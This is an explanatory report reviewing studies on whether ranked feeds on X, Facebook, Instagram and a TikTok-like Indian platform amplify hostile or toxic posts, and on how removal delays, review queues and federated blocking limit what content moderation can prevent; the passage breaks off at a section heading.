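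The best objection to the feedback loop idea is that the system also learns from negative reactions. If people report hostile posts or mute their authors, the model should learn to predict more reports and mutes for similar posts and rank them lower. The experiment didn't test this, because participants could like or share articles but not report or hide them.

On X, this correction probably works better for some viewers than for others. According to comments in X's code, a negative reaction mainly affects what the system recommends to people who behave similarly. People who report insults, and others like them, should therefore see fewer, while people who enjoy insults continue to see them. The correction also depends on people using negative reactions, such as reporting, when a post upsets them. Someone who always argues with insulting posts and never reports them gives the model more evidence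 that they will reply to the next one, even if every one upsets them.

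## Tests of whether ranking amplifies hostile posts

Ranked feeds contained more hostile or toxic posts than chronological ones on Facebook in 2020, Twitter in 2023 and X in 2024, but not on Instagram in 2020. Personalised ranking on a TikTok-like platform in India in 2023 showed more toxic posts to people who already viewed many of them, and fewer to people who viewed hardly any.

### Twitter's feed in February 2023

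For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the feeds of 806 American Twitter users between 11 and 27 February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, hiding the page so that nobody could read them early. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then read both sets, shuffled together, and answered questions about each tweet.

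For each political tweet, participants judged whether the author was hostile to an opposing political group. Hostility was 0.24 standard deviations higher in the ranked feed, where 46% of political tweets were hostile, compared with 38% in the chronological feed. Anger increased even more, by 0.47 standard deviations across all tweets and 0.75 among political ones. Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4 label the tweets and got similar results, so the difference doesn't depend on how participants read them.

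The comparison rules out the explanation that people see hostile tweets only because they follow hostile accounts, but people might still like those accounts' hostile tweets best. To check this, Milli and colleagues asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. Participants wanted the ranked feed's tweets slightly more than the chronological feed's overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so time spent is a poor guide to which political tweets people say they want.

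The researchers then built each person a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that they most wanted to see. It contained less hostility than Twitter's ranked feed, almost entirely because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. People apparently object to hostility mainly when they or their allies are the target. But with only about twenty tweets to choose from, the third feed could include few polite tweets from political opponents, even if readers would have welcomed them.

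The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats (56%, compared with 43% in a 2020 national survey). The study measured political hostility rather than rudeness, so a politely worded attack counted as hostile.

In an earlier and much larger test, summarised in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), Twitter gave about 2 million randomly chosen users a chronological feed. It found that ranking amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, but found no sign that ranking amplified politically extreme groups. This doesn't contradict the result on hostility, because how extreme a politician's views are doesn't determine how hostile their posts are.

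### Toxic posts on X in November 2024

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes the test that comes closest to measuring toxic posts on X. The researchers ran 1,120 accounts from 5 to 28 November 2024, just after the US presidential election. The language model GPT-4o controlled each account according to one of 14 invented personas, which the researchers based on census and political survey data. Each account had four daily sessions on the For You feed and four on the chronological Following feed. Together, the accounts recorded more than 200,000 appearances of posts.

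Morosini and colleagues counted a post as toxic if the classifier Detoxify scored it above 0.5. They calculated amplification as

A = (r₁ / r₀ − 1) × 100%,

where r₁ is the share of toxic posts in the For You feed and r₀ is their share in the Following feed. If the shares were 3% and 2%, for example, A would be 50%. The For You feed amplified toxic posts and also polarising ones, which set social groups against each other in a moral conflict. The amount of amplification varied sharply with the persona's political views.

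The accounts could like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it, but could not reply. X showed them extra toxic posts even though they had never argued with anyone. X may have predicted their reactions from those of similar users, or toxic posts may simply have been more common among the posts by strangers that the For You feed adds. The researchers also told GPT-4o to do something active at least once every five posts, which is more often than many people do.

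A 2023 audit by Bouchaud and colleagues also found that Twitter's ranked feed favoured emotional and toxic content, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026).

### Values and replies on X in autumn 2024

X might amplify hostile posts because it treats an angry reply as a sign of interest. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. They matched the sample to the US population by ethnicity, gender and party.

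The researchers studied the values that posts expressed, not their toxicity or hostility. Participants rated how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and concern for nature, and a language model labelled the values in each post. The researchers then took all the posts from accounts a participant followed and examined which ones X had chosen for the For You feed. This comparison left out posts from accounts the participant did not follow.

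For each participant, the researchers compared two rankings of the 19 values, one by how much the participant cared about each value and the other by how much X amplified it. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The average was −0.150, so X tended to amplify values that people cared about less. It was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. By contrast, the correlation was 0.302 between how much participants cared about each value and how common it was among all posts from the accounts they followed.

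Epstein and colleagues repeated the study with a plan fixed in advance. The correlation was again negative for Democrats (−0.199) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.037). The evidence for a mismatch is therefore fairly strong among Democrats, while the Republican result is consistent with no mismatch.

The gap between the parties could exist even if X treated their members the same way. Posts about obeying rules, protecting society and keeping traditions gained the most from ranking, while posts about caring for others lost. If Republicans tend to rank the first group of values higher than Democrats do, the same formula would suit them better.

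Replies might explain why X amplified posts that clashed with people's values. Participants mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. For reposts, the correlation was 0.408 among Democrats and 0.284 among Republicans. For replies, it was −0.070 among Democrats and only 0.056 among Republicans, so Democrats were slightly more likely to reply to posts that clashed with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but X gives them much more weight than likes. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which Democrats reply to posts to object to them, X treats the replies as a sign of interest, and it then shows them more posts they object to.

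This account is plausible but rests on only about 65 replies, or 6.8% of the 961 interactions (by 149 people) to which the researchers could match values. The study is also observational. Nobody changed the reply weight to see whether the feed improved, and the researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Epstein told 404 Media, in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), that X might also just have more right-wing posts.

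Stanford HAI overstates the finding when it says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, since this was true only of replies, and only among Democrats. The word "Ragebait" in 404 Media's headline is also misleading, because a post can clash with somebody's values without being hostile, as a friendly post about a religious festival may for an atheist. A hostile post may also fit a reader's values well, for example if it insults a politician they dislike.

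### X's claim to have fixed the reply problem

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the study in August 2026. In a post that 404 Media quotes, Bier wrote that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor", and that X had known angry replies were causing people to see more ragebait. This supports the explanation Epstein and colleagues proposed, and Bier had access to X's internal data. But Bier also said the problem was over, because the month before, X had given the reply predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", which cut ragebait to about a tenth of its former level.

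The bonus for mutual followers in X's August code adds 15 to the reply weight of 5, so the total of 20 is only four times the original weight. Bier may have been describing the added 15 loosely, or X may have used a different setting in July.

A bonus for friends' posts could reduce ragebait in the feed without lowering any hostile post's score, because it could move friends' posts above strangers' hostile ones. If a stranger wrote the hostile post in the earlier worked example, it would score 0.085, still ahead of the civil post's 0.077. If a friend wrote the civil post, the bonus would raise its score to 0.227. But a friend's hostile post would gain even more, so the bonus should replace strangers' ragebait with friends' posts, including friends' ragebait.

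A tenfold reduction would require friends' posts to replace about nine in ten of the ragebait posts people had been seeing. That seems possible for someone with hundreds of mutual followers, but not for someone who mainly follows celebrities and news accounts. Bier didn't define ragebait or say how X had counted it.

X could test the claim by withholding the bonus from a random group of users and publishing how many ragebait posts per 1,000 each group saw. The people labeling the posts shouldn't know which group saw them, and X would need to count friends' posts separately. Outside researchers could run a weaker test with feeds that volunteers recorded before and after July 2026. If the bonus caused the drop, it should have been much larger for people with many mutual followers than for people with few. Equal drops would point to some other change.

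### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election. They gave some consenting users a chronological feed for three months, while others kept the ranked one.

On Facebook, the chronological feed contained 43% fewer uncivil posts than the ranked feed, according to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). This means the ranked feed contained about 75% more than the chronological one (1/0.57 ≈ 1.75). Uncivil posts made up about 3.2% of what participants saw on average. On Instagram, where they made up about 1.6% of feeds, the chronological feed did not reduce them.

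Without ranking, posts from untrustworthy sources increased by 68.8% on Facebook, from an average of 2.6% of the feed, and by 22.1% on Instagram, from 1.3%. Political posts also rose by 15.2% on Facebook. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* explains that Meta's ranking demoted sources that repeatedly shared misinformation, which a chronological feed does not do. A platform that turned off ranking to reduce incivility could therefore show people more false claims.

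Meta's ranking in 2020 combined predicted engagement with rules against certain content, and the experiment switched off both, so it measured their net effect on uncivil posts. If some of those rules also demoted uncivil posts, predicted engagement alone would have amplified them by more than 75%.

Two related experiments on Facebook changed which posts people saw but left ranking on. In one, researchers removed reshared posts from people's feeds. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* argues from several studies that reshared posts tend to be more divisive, and that ranking for reshares makes feeds more divisive. But according to Platformer, people saw more uncivil content without reshares, and less political news. The posts that replaced the reshares may have been ruder, and a post can also be divisive without being uncivil.

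The other experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut posts from politically like-minded sources by a third. This also reduced uncivil content. Much of the incivility people saw on Facebook evidently came from their own side, which fits the finding that attacks on opponents appeal to allies.

### Random posts in India in 2023

Aarushi Kalra's experiment, *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, replaced personalised ranking with posts chosen largely at random. The platform, which Kalra calls TipTop to protect its identity, has about 200 million users and ranks posts to maximise the time people spend on it. From 10 February 2023, TipTop gave about 2 million users the random feed and kept about 6 million on the usual one as a control group. Kalra studied 231,814 active users who read Hindi and counted a post as toxic if Perspective scored its text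 above 0.2.

Over the first month, users in the control group viewed an average of 19 toxic posts. Users with random feeds viewed 27% fewer toxic posts and 14% fewer posts of all kinds, and spent 35% less time on the platform. Judging from these averages, roughly half of the fall in toxic views happened because people viewed fewer posts overall. The toxic share of the posts they viewed fell by about 15% (1 − 0.73/0.86), which is a better measure of how far personalisation had favoured toxic posts.

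The average combines opposite effects, because personalisation showed some users more toxic posts and others fewer. Kalra divided users into fifths by how much of their feed had been toxic before the experiment. In the top fifth, users who kept their personalised feeds viewed 38 toxic posts in the month, and those with random feeds viewed 49% fewer. In the bottom fifth, users with personalised feeds viewed 10 toxic posts, and those with random feeds viewed 3 more.

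TipTop replaced each user's estimated tastes with a random set close to the average user's, so the baseline was roughly a feed for somebody with typical interests, not an even sample of everything on the platform. Moving everyone towards the average should reduce views of toxic posts for users who had many and increase them for those who had few, which is what happened.

Users' sharing changed less than their viewing. Toxic shares fell by 20%, and users with random feeds were 18% more likely to share a toxic post if they saw one. Kalra concludes that existing tastes explain most toxic sharing. On TipTop, at least, much of the effect of ranking was to match toxic posts with people inclined to share them.

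### Exposure and attitudes

Seeing more hostility doesn't necessarily make people more hostile. Milli and colleagues found that people felt slightly worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, immediately after reading tweets from the ranked feed than after reading tweets from the chronological feed. Longer experiments have not found a lasting effect of this kind.

Guess and colleagues detected no change in how much people disliked the other party, or in several other political attitudes, after three months of chronological feeds. Kalra surveyed more than 8,000 users in India and found no difference in political attitudes between those with random feeds and those with personalised ones. The survey was large enough to rule out differences of 5 percentage points.

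In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on X between July and September 2023, randomly assigning 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some participants had previously used the ranked feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching ranking on and off. Neither change affected people's dislike of the other party.

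Switching ranking on made people's policy priorities more conservative by 0.11 standard deviations and moved their views on the war in Ukraine 0.12 standard deviations towards Russia's position. Switching it off had no comparable effect. This may be because people who tried the ranked feed began following conservative activists, and those who later left it kept following the accounts they had found there.

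Gauthier and colleagues classified posts by their politics but not their tone, so their experiment can't show whether X amplified hostility. They found that political activists wrote 27.3% of the posts in the ranked feed and 21.5% in the chronological one, while news organisations wrote 11.3% and 26.7% respectively. If activists attack opponents more often than news organisations do, this difference in who appears could by itself make the ranked feed more hostile.

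These results concern only attitudes, so they don't establish that ranking is harmless, although they are sometimes used to argue this. In one Facebook experiment, Guess and colleagues found a large change in exposure to uncivil posts but no detectable change in attitudes. A person can also dislike seeing insults, or stop posting because of them, without changing their opinion of a political party. These experiments also changed feeds for only a small minority of users, so they can't detect effects that would appear only if everyone's feed changed and people no longer had a reason to write hostile posts.

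### Would hostile posts spread without ranking?

In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) argue that the structure of social media may be more to blame than ranking. They simulated a network of 500 users, with GPT-4o-mini playing each one according to a profile from an American election survey. Users could post about news stories, repost others' posts and follow one another. After 10,000 steps, users with stronger partisan views had slightly more followers (correlation 0.11) and reposts (0.09).

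Larooij and Törnberg describe this as happening without a recommendation algorithm, but half of each user's timeline consisted of strangers' posts that had already attracted many reposts, which is a simple kind of engagement-based ranking. Their chronological version is a fairer test because it showed strangers' posts in order of time. In it, the most popular user ended up with an average of 56 followers, down from 203, so attention was much less concentrated. But the link between strong partisan views and influence became stronger.

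Reposting is the likely mechanism. A repost introduces an author to new readers, some of whom follow the author and repost later posts. If people prefer to repost partisan material, partisan authors gain followers even when the feed treats every post alike. The reblog counts from Pleroma, a real network, are consistent with this.

The simulation is much weaker evidence about hostile posts than the tests on real feeds. It measured users' partisanship rather than the hostility of their posts, and a correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in follower numbers. The language model may also have imitated common descriptions of partisans, since it was trained on many accounts of political arguments online.

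Simulations of this kind can sometimes predict the direction of a real effect. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) used 13,835 simulated users to test ways of getting people to engage with verified news. Adding news posts to their feeds increased engagement with news, as it had in a comparable study of real people. Moving news posts higher in the feed had the largest effect in the simulation, but the comparison with real people covered only the added posts. The matching result is some reason to take simulations seriously, but it doesn't validate a different simulation about partisan influence.

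Even if Larooij and Törnberg are right, ranking can still make the problem worse. People may repost hostile posts even in a chronological feed, but ranking may show those posts to more people than the reposts alone would. Tests that compare a ranked feed with a chronological one measure only this additional exposure.

### Why the results differ

The table lists what each test compared with the ranked feed and what it measured.

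| Study | Platform and date of data | Baseline | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Twitter, February 2023 | Ten newest tweets from followed accounts | Hostility to an opposing political group | 0.24 standard deviations more with ranking |
| Morosini and colleagues | X, November 2024 | Chronological feed | Detoxify score above 0.5 | More toxic posts with ranking |
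| Epstein and colleagues | X, September and October 2024 | All collected posts from followed accounts | Match between amplified values and the user's own | −0.229 for Democrats, −0.041 for Republicans |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook, 2020 | Chronological feed | Uncivil posts | 43% fewer without ranking |
| Guess and colleagues | Instagram, 2020 | Chronological feed | Uncivil posts | No decrease without ranking |
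| *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* | TikTok-like platform in India, from February 2023 | Largely random posts | Perspective score above 0.2 | 27% fewer toxic views without personalisation |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, July to September 2023 | Chronological feed | Political leaning of posts | More conservative posts with ranking |

A feed can seem to amplify hostile posts or reduce them, depending on the baseline. Suppose 4% of posts from the accounts you follow are hostile, compared with 10% of all posts on the platform. A ranked feed shows you 50 posts from accounts you follow, including 2 hostile ones, and 50 from strangers, including 4 hostile ones, so 6% of your feed is hostile. That is 50% more than in a chronological feed of accounts you follow, but 40% less than in a random sample of the whole platform. If a researcher looks only at the posts from accounts you follow, as Epstein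 and colleagues did, ranking seems to make no difference, because 2 out of 50 is also 4%.

None of these baselines is neutral. A chronological feed favours accounts that post often, which may be why news organisations filled so much of it on X. It also depends on whom people follow, which ranking influences. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people who had switched to the ranked feed had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had not switched. If people find hostile accounts through ranking and then follow them, those accounts' posts appear in both feeds, and comparing the feeds understates ranking's cumulative effect.

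A chronological feed is still the most useful baseline for a moderator who wants to know how many more people see hostile posts because of ranking, since platforms can offer one and some do. An engineer deciding how much weight to give replies would do best to compare the ranked feed with a version in which only that weight is changed. No independent researcher in these studies could make that comparison, because it requires control of the platform's ranking.

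Platforms also rank for different things. TipTop ranked for time spent, while X gave great weight to replies, so arguments could raise a post's position more directly on X. Instagram had fewer uncivil posts to amplify than Facebook in 2020, but the results don't show why ranking had no effect on uncivil posts on Instagram. The most recent feeds in these tests are from November 2024, before X introduced its bonus for friends' posts and the other changes of 2026, so the tests don't show whether X amplifies toxic posts now.

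Finally, the studies defined hostility differently. Milli and colleagues asked readers about political hostility, while Kalra used a toxicity classifier with a threshold of 0.2 and Morosini and colleagues used one with a threshold of 0.5. If ranking mainly favours politely worded attacks, counting only toxic posts will show less amplification than asking readers about hostility, even on the same feed.

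## How fast spread limits what removal can achieve

Removing a toxic post prevents only the views it would have received afterward. On platforms where posts spread quickly, those may be a small share of the total.

### The share of exposure that removal averts

Suppose a post's remaining exposure halves every h hours. If a moderator removes the post after t hours, the share of its total exposure that the removal averts is

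2^(−t/h).

Suppose a post has a half-life of 2 hours, meaning that half of its remaining exposure occurs every 2 hours. Removing it 6 hours after posting, or after three half-lives, would prevent 12.5% of its total exposure. Removing it after 1 hour would prevent 71%.

The same delay can therefore matter little on one platform and make removal almost useless on another. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) cites half-lives of 24 minutes for posts on Twitter, 105 minutes on Facebook, 20 hours on Instagram and 8.8 days on YouTube. By the formula, removal after 24 hours prevents 92% of the exposure on YouTube and 44% on Instagram, but less than 0.01% on Facebook or Twitter.

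The formula understates how much engagement late removals can prevent, because interest in a post usually fades quickly at first and then more slowly. *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) covers 2.6 million Facebook posts by news and entertainment pages, tracked from 17 June to 1 August 2023. The posts took a median of three hours to get half of their engagement, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025), but only 83.5% of engagement came within 48 hours. With a constant half-life of three hours, almost all of it would have come by then.

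Schneider and Rizoiu's model allows for this slow fading, and also for the further posts that a harmful post provokes. They fitted it to tweets from July to December 2022 with the hashtags #climatescam and #americafirst. Let n be the average number of harmful posts that one harmful post directly generates, and d the number it generates before a moderator removes it. The share of later harmful posts that removal averts is then

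(n − d) / (1 − d).

For #climatescam, n was typically 0.75, so a harmful post started a chain of 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 posts on average, including itself. Half of the direct responses came within about 7 minutes, but according to the model, 14% came after the first day. If moderators remove every harmful post in the chain 24 hours after it appears, d is about 0.65 and the average chain shrinks to 2.8 posts, a reduction of 29%. For #americafirst, the reduction was only 13%, because each post led to fewer others (n was 0.44) and there were fewer later posts for removal to prevent.

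These results depend on the generous assumptions that moderators find every harmful post in the chain and that harmful posts spread in the same way as harmless ones with the same hashtag. The model also counts posts, not the people who saw them.

### What Facebook's removals prevented

Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, estimated how much engagement real removals prevented. They used Facebook posts by 2,551 American news publishers and commentators from 14 December 2020 to 15 January 2021. When a post disappeared, they used the way engagement usually grew on surviving posts from the same page to estimate how much more the post would have received, and counted that amount as prevented.

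Between 14 December and 3 January, 3,843 posts disappeared, half of them within about 21 hours of posting. These removals prevented 21.2% of the engagement the posts would otherwise have received. The true percentage is probably lower, because posts were checked only once a day and could have stayed up for another 24 hours after the last check that found them.

After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January, Facebook changed its rules, and from 12 January it seems to have applied them to older posts. In that period, removing posts more than 30 hours after they were published prevented only 0.6% of their predicted engagement.

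Edelson and colleagues got a similar result for 2023, when removals prevented 24% to 30% of predicted engagement. Laura Edelson, who worked on both studies, blames a mismatch between "a fast feed algorithm and slow content moderation".

Both studies leave out posts that Facebook blocked before publication, and they would have missed many that it removed within hours. Their results therefore apply to posts that got past Facebook's automatic filters, not to moderation as a whole. Neither study scored the posts for toxicity, and most of the removed posts in the 2023 data were some kind of spam. If toxic posts gain engagement faster than spam, removing them just as quickly would prevent even less of their engagement.

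### How long posts stay up

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to record their moderation decisions in a public database. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used the records for 2024 to estimate the average time between posting and removal. It was about 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube.

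These figures cover only content that the platforms classified as illegal, which excludes most toxic posts, and over 90% of the YouTube cases concerned copyright. The more relevant figures, for hate speech, were 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok. The figure for harassment on TikTok was 4 days.

Other studies of the same database found much shorter delays. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci found in *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) that TikTok applied 89% of its decisions in late 2023 on the day of posting. They didn't limit their analysis to illegal content, which makes up less than 1% of the records. *Automated Transparency* (2024) gives an average of 3.9 days for content posted after the database opened on 25 September 2023, compared with 458 days for older content. But the database was still new, so none of the recent posts could have been up for long, and 3.9 days is too low an estimate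 of how long such posts usually stay up.

Truong and colleagues also simulated how illegal posts spread among about 10,000 accounts, using real Twitter connections. When posts were removed after an average delay of less than nine hours, removal cut views of illegal posts by roughly 95% or more. With an average delay of one day, it cut views by about 60%. When the average delay exceeded 46 days, removal no longer reduced the amount of illegal content in people's feeds.

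The 60% is surprisingly high, given that Facebook's removals in 2020 prevented only 21% of engagement after a similar delay. In the simulation, removal happens at random times, so some posts disappear within minutes and others last for days. If the average delay is a hours, the share of exposure averted becomes

1 / (1 + 0.69a/h).

With an average delay of 24 hours, this gives 60% for a half-life of about 25 hours, but only 15% for one of three hours, as on Facebook in 2023. The simulation probably overstates what removal within a day can achieve on a fast feed.

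Handling reports faster would solve only part of the problem. In transparency reports for 2024, most platforms reported a median response time of under 24 hours after a notice, so much of the delay seems to come before anyone flags the post. A legal deadline that starts with the notice can't shorten that earlier period. Germany and Austria used to require platforms to remove obviously illegal content within 24 hours. Truong and colleagues point out that the Digital Services Act has no fixed deadline and only requires platforms to act "expeditiously", although Schneider and Rizoiu describe it as setting the same 24-hour limit.

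Short deadlines also give moderators less time to judge difficult cases. France's Constitutional Council struck down a law that set such deadlines because it threatened freedom of expression. Truong and colleagues recommend immediately removing only obvious cases and making doubtful posts less visible until someone reviews them.

### Which posts reach a moderator

How soon somebody reports a post depends partly on how many people see it. Suppose 500,000 people see a rude joke and 1 in 10,000 reports it, while 40 people see a threat in a reply and 1 in 20 reports it. The joke gets 50 reports and the threat gets 2, so a moderator who starts with the most reported posts will deal with the joke first. Dividing reports by views would put the threat first, at 5% against 0.01%. But the threat's rate would have been zero if those two people hadn't reported it.

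Platforms can look for violations themselves instead of waiting for reports. In one quarter before March 2025, YouTube removed 9.46 million videos, and users were the first to flag only 2.8% of them, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. On Facebook, the company's own systems found 23.6% of the hate speech it removed when it first published this rate, and more than 97% by October 2021. The rate leaves out posts that nobody found, so it "doesn't tell us what we are missing" (Facebook, 2021).

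Software is less useful for detecting abuse aimed at one person, because the meaning of a message often depends on who is involved. "Saw you at the bus stop again" may be friendly when a neighbour sends it but frightening when a stalker does. For this reason, Meta relies partly on user reports to find bullying, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. Such a message may have only one reader, so if that person doesn't report it, probably nobody will.

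User reports have become more important on Meta's platforms since 2025, when the company limited its proactive searches to the most serious violations, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

### Ordering the review queue

Facebook used to review reported posts in chronological order. By August 2020, it ranked them by how viral they were, how severe the harm was and how likely they were to break a rule, according to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020). In guidance updated in November 2024, Meta lists the same three factors but doesn't give their weights. Meta says reviewers had previously spent most of their time on user-reported posts, many of which were minor violations or clearly broke no rule.

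To reduce total exposure, moderators should start with the posts that will get the most further views. In the 2023 Facebook data, the top 1% of English-language posts received 58% of all engagement. Goldstein and colleagues found that viral posts gained an average of 1,583 reactions in the hour before their median removal time, while ordinary posts gained 7.5. Removing one viral post an hour earlier would therefore prevent as much engagement as doing the same for about 210 ordinary posts. Yet viral posts stayed up slightly longer than ordinary ones, for a median of 24 hours.

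A post's current view count is a poor guide to how soon moderators should review it. A post with a million views may have almost no audience left, while a new one with 500 views may be about to reach 100,000 people. Edelson and colleagues built a model that predicts a post's future engagement, and suggest using such predictions to set the order of review. Schneider and Rizoiu advise people who flag harmful content to focus on posts likely to generate more than 0.8 further harmful posts each, because removing these within a day could still avert over half of the harm.

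However, a queue ordered by predicted views would leave a threat containing someone's home address near the bottom if few people were likely to see it. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) accounts for severity by defining a post's total impact as its number of views multiplied by the impact of each view. If an insult to a politician will get 200,000 more views and the threat will get 50, the threat must do 4,000 times as much harm per view to rank equally. Facebook acknowledged that it couldn't compare different harms numerically, so it sorted them into categories.

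Multiplying by views also makes little sense for a threat, since one reading is enough to frighten the target. Reviewing the most severe posts first would deal with threats sooner, but merely rude posts would wait until most of their audience had seen them. A platform could avoid both problems by having one team review threats and targeted harassment in order of severity and another review other posts in order of predicted views.

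### Counting removals and measuring views

The number of posts a platform removes is a poor measure of what its users saw. Suppose moderators remove 1,000 toxic posts after 10 views each but miss one that gets a million views. The post they missed accounts for 99% of the views of toxic posts.

Meta and YouTube therefore also estimate the share of all views that go to content that breaks their rules, which Meta calls prevalence and YouTube calls the violative view rate. Google explains that YouTube calculates its rate by sampling views and having reviewers check the videos, so the estimate can include videos that nobody had reported. Facebook (2019) argued for prevalence on the same grounds, saying that people sometimes see harmful content mainly because nobody detects it.

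Figures for early removal and for views of violating content can give very different impressions. YouTube (2021) reported that it removed 75% of violating videos before they had 10 views, but that violating videos still got 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views. Violent and graphic content got about 0.2% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 0.15% at the end of 2025, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The share of views stayed about the same for most other types of violation.

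Measured prevalence can also change even if people see the same posts. The measured prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose in the third quarter of 2025, but Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes this largely to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. YouTube's rate rose slightly after it tightened its gambling rules in early 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Relaxing a rule lowers measured prevalence, because posts that the new rule allows no longer count as violations. Engadget notes that Meta rewrote its hate speech rules to allow some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people. People could have seen more of these posts after that change even if measured prevalence stayed steady.

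A measure based on all views can also hide a large increase in abuse against a small group. In June 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, compared comments aimed at US lawmakers before and after Meta relaxed its moderation. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reported that threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, hateful comments from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and bullying and harassment from 15,700 to 39,900. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reported Meta's reply that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025".

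Both could be right. If each of the roughly 23,000 additional hateful comments got 100 views, that would be 2.3 million views. On a platform with 100 billion views, this would raise prevalence by about 0.002 percentage points, too little to notice in Meta's published figures, which are ranges 0.01 points wide. But the campaign group's counts don't show whether abuse became a larger share of the comments, because the lawmakers may also have received more comments overall.

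For bullying, prevalence is an even weaker guide to what individual targets experience. Meta counts only cases that reviewers can recognise without a deeper understanding of the context, so it would probably leave out a message like the one about the bus stop.

### Moderation across independent servers

On Mastodon and Pleroma, no single moderator is responsible for the whole network. A boost can carry a post to servers with different rules, but only the administrator of the author's server can remove the post or punish its author, as Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024) explain in *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*. Other administrators can try to persuade that administrator to act, or filter or block the author's server. Toxic posts on Pleroma reached three servers on average, so several moderators may have to deal with the same post.

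Suppose the author's server allows a toxic post, and three other servers with equal audiences filter it out after 2, 6 and 24 hours. Each filter protects only that server's users. If the half-life of exposure is 2 hours, the filters prevent 50%, 12.5% and almost none of the exposure on their servers, or about 21% across the three.

Most Mastodon moderators are part-time volunteers, and servers that depend on donations can rarely pay them, according to Spencer-Smith and Tomaz (2025) in *Labour pains*. Volunteers often know their communities well enough to judge context, but a small team may not have anyone available when a post starts to spread. Mastodon grew from 300,000 to 2.5 million monthly active users in the two months after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, which gave these teams many more users to moderate.

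Administrators can avoid the delay by blocking a server in advance. This makes t zero in the formula, so the block prevents all exposure to that server's posts, including the harmless ones. Administrators of many large Mastodon servers did this in 2019 when Gab joined the network. They can also silence a server, which still lets their users follow its accounts but stops them from boosting its posts to others on their own server.

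Some administrators use shared blocklists, which save work but can spread one person's mistake to many servers. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 Mastodon moderators for *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* and found that they were cautious about blocking servers wrongly.

Colglazier and colleagues studied what happened to users after 214 server blocks on Mastodon and Pleroma in 2021 and 2022. They followed 258 accounts on blocked servers and 150 on the servers that blocked them. Each account had replied to someone on the other side before the block. The researchers compared each account's posts in the 13 weeks before and after the block with those of a similar account that no block had affected.

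Accounts on blocked servers became about 21% less active relative to the comparison accounts. Accounts on the blocking servers showed no clear drop in activity, so administrators may be able to protect their users without driving them away. The average toxicity of posts didn't change detectably on either side. If blocked users post less and their posts are just as toxic, they should write fewer toxic posts in total, unless they move to new accounts elsewhere.

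The researchers excluded accounts affected by blocks on more than one day, so the results may not apply to servers that many other servers block.

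## What platforms gain and lose by limiting toxic posts

Most large social media platforms earn money from advertisements, so they lose revenue if people scroll less. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains that a platform may therefore have a financial reason to favour harmful but engaging posts. When researchers hid toxic posts from Facebook users in 2022, those users scrolled less. The effect was smaller on Twitter. When other researchers reordered feeds in 2024 and 2025 instead of hiding posts, people spent more time on X.

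### Hiding toxic posts for six weeks

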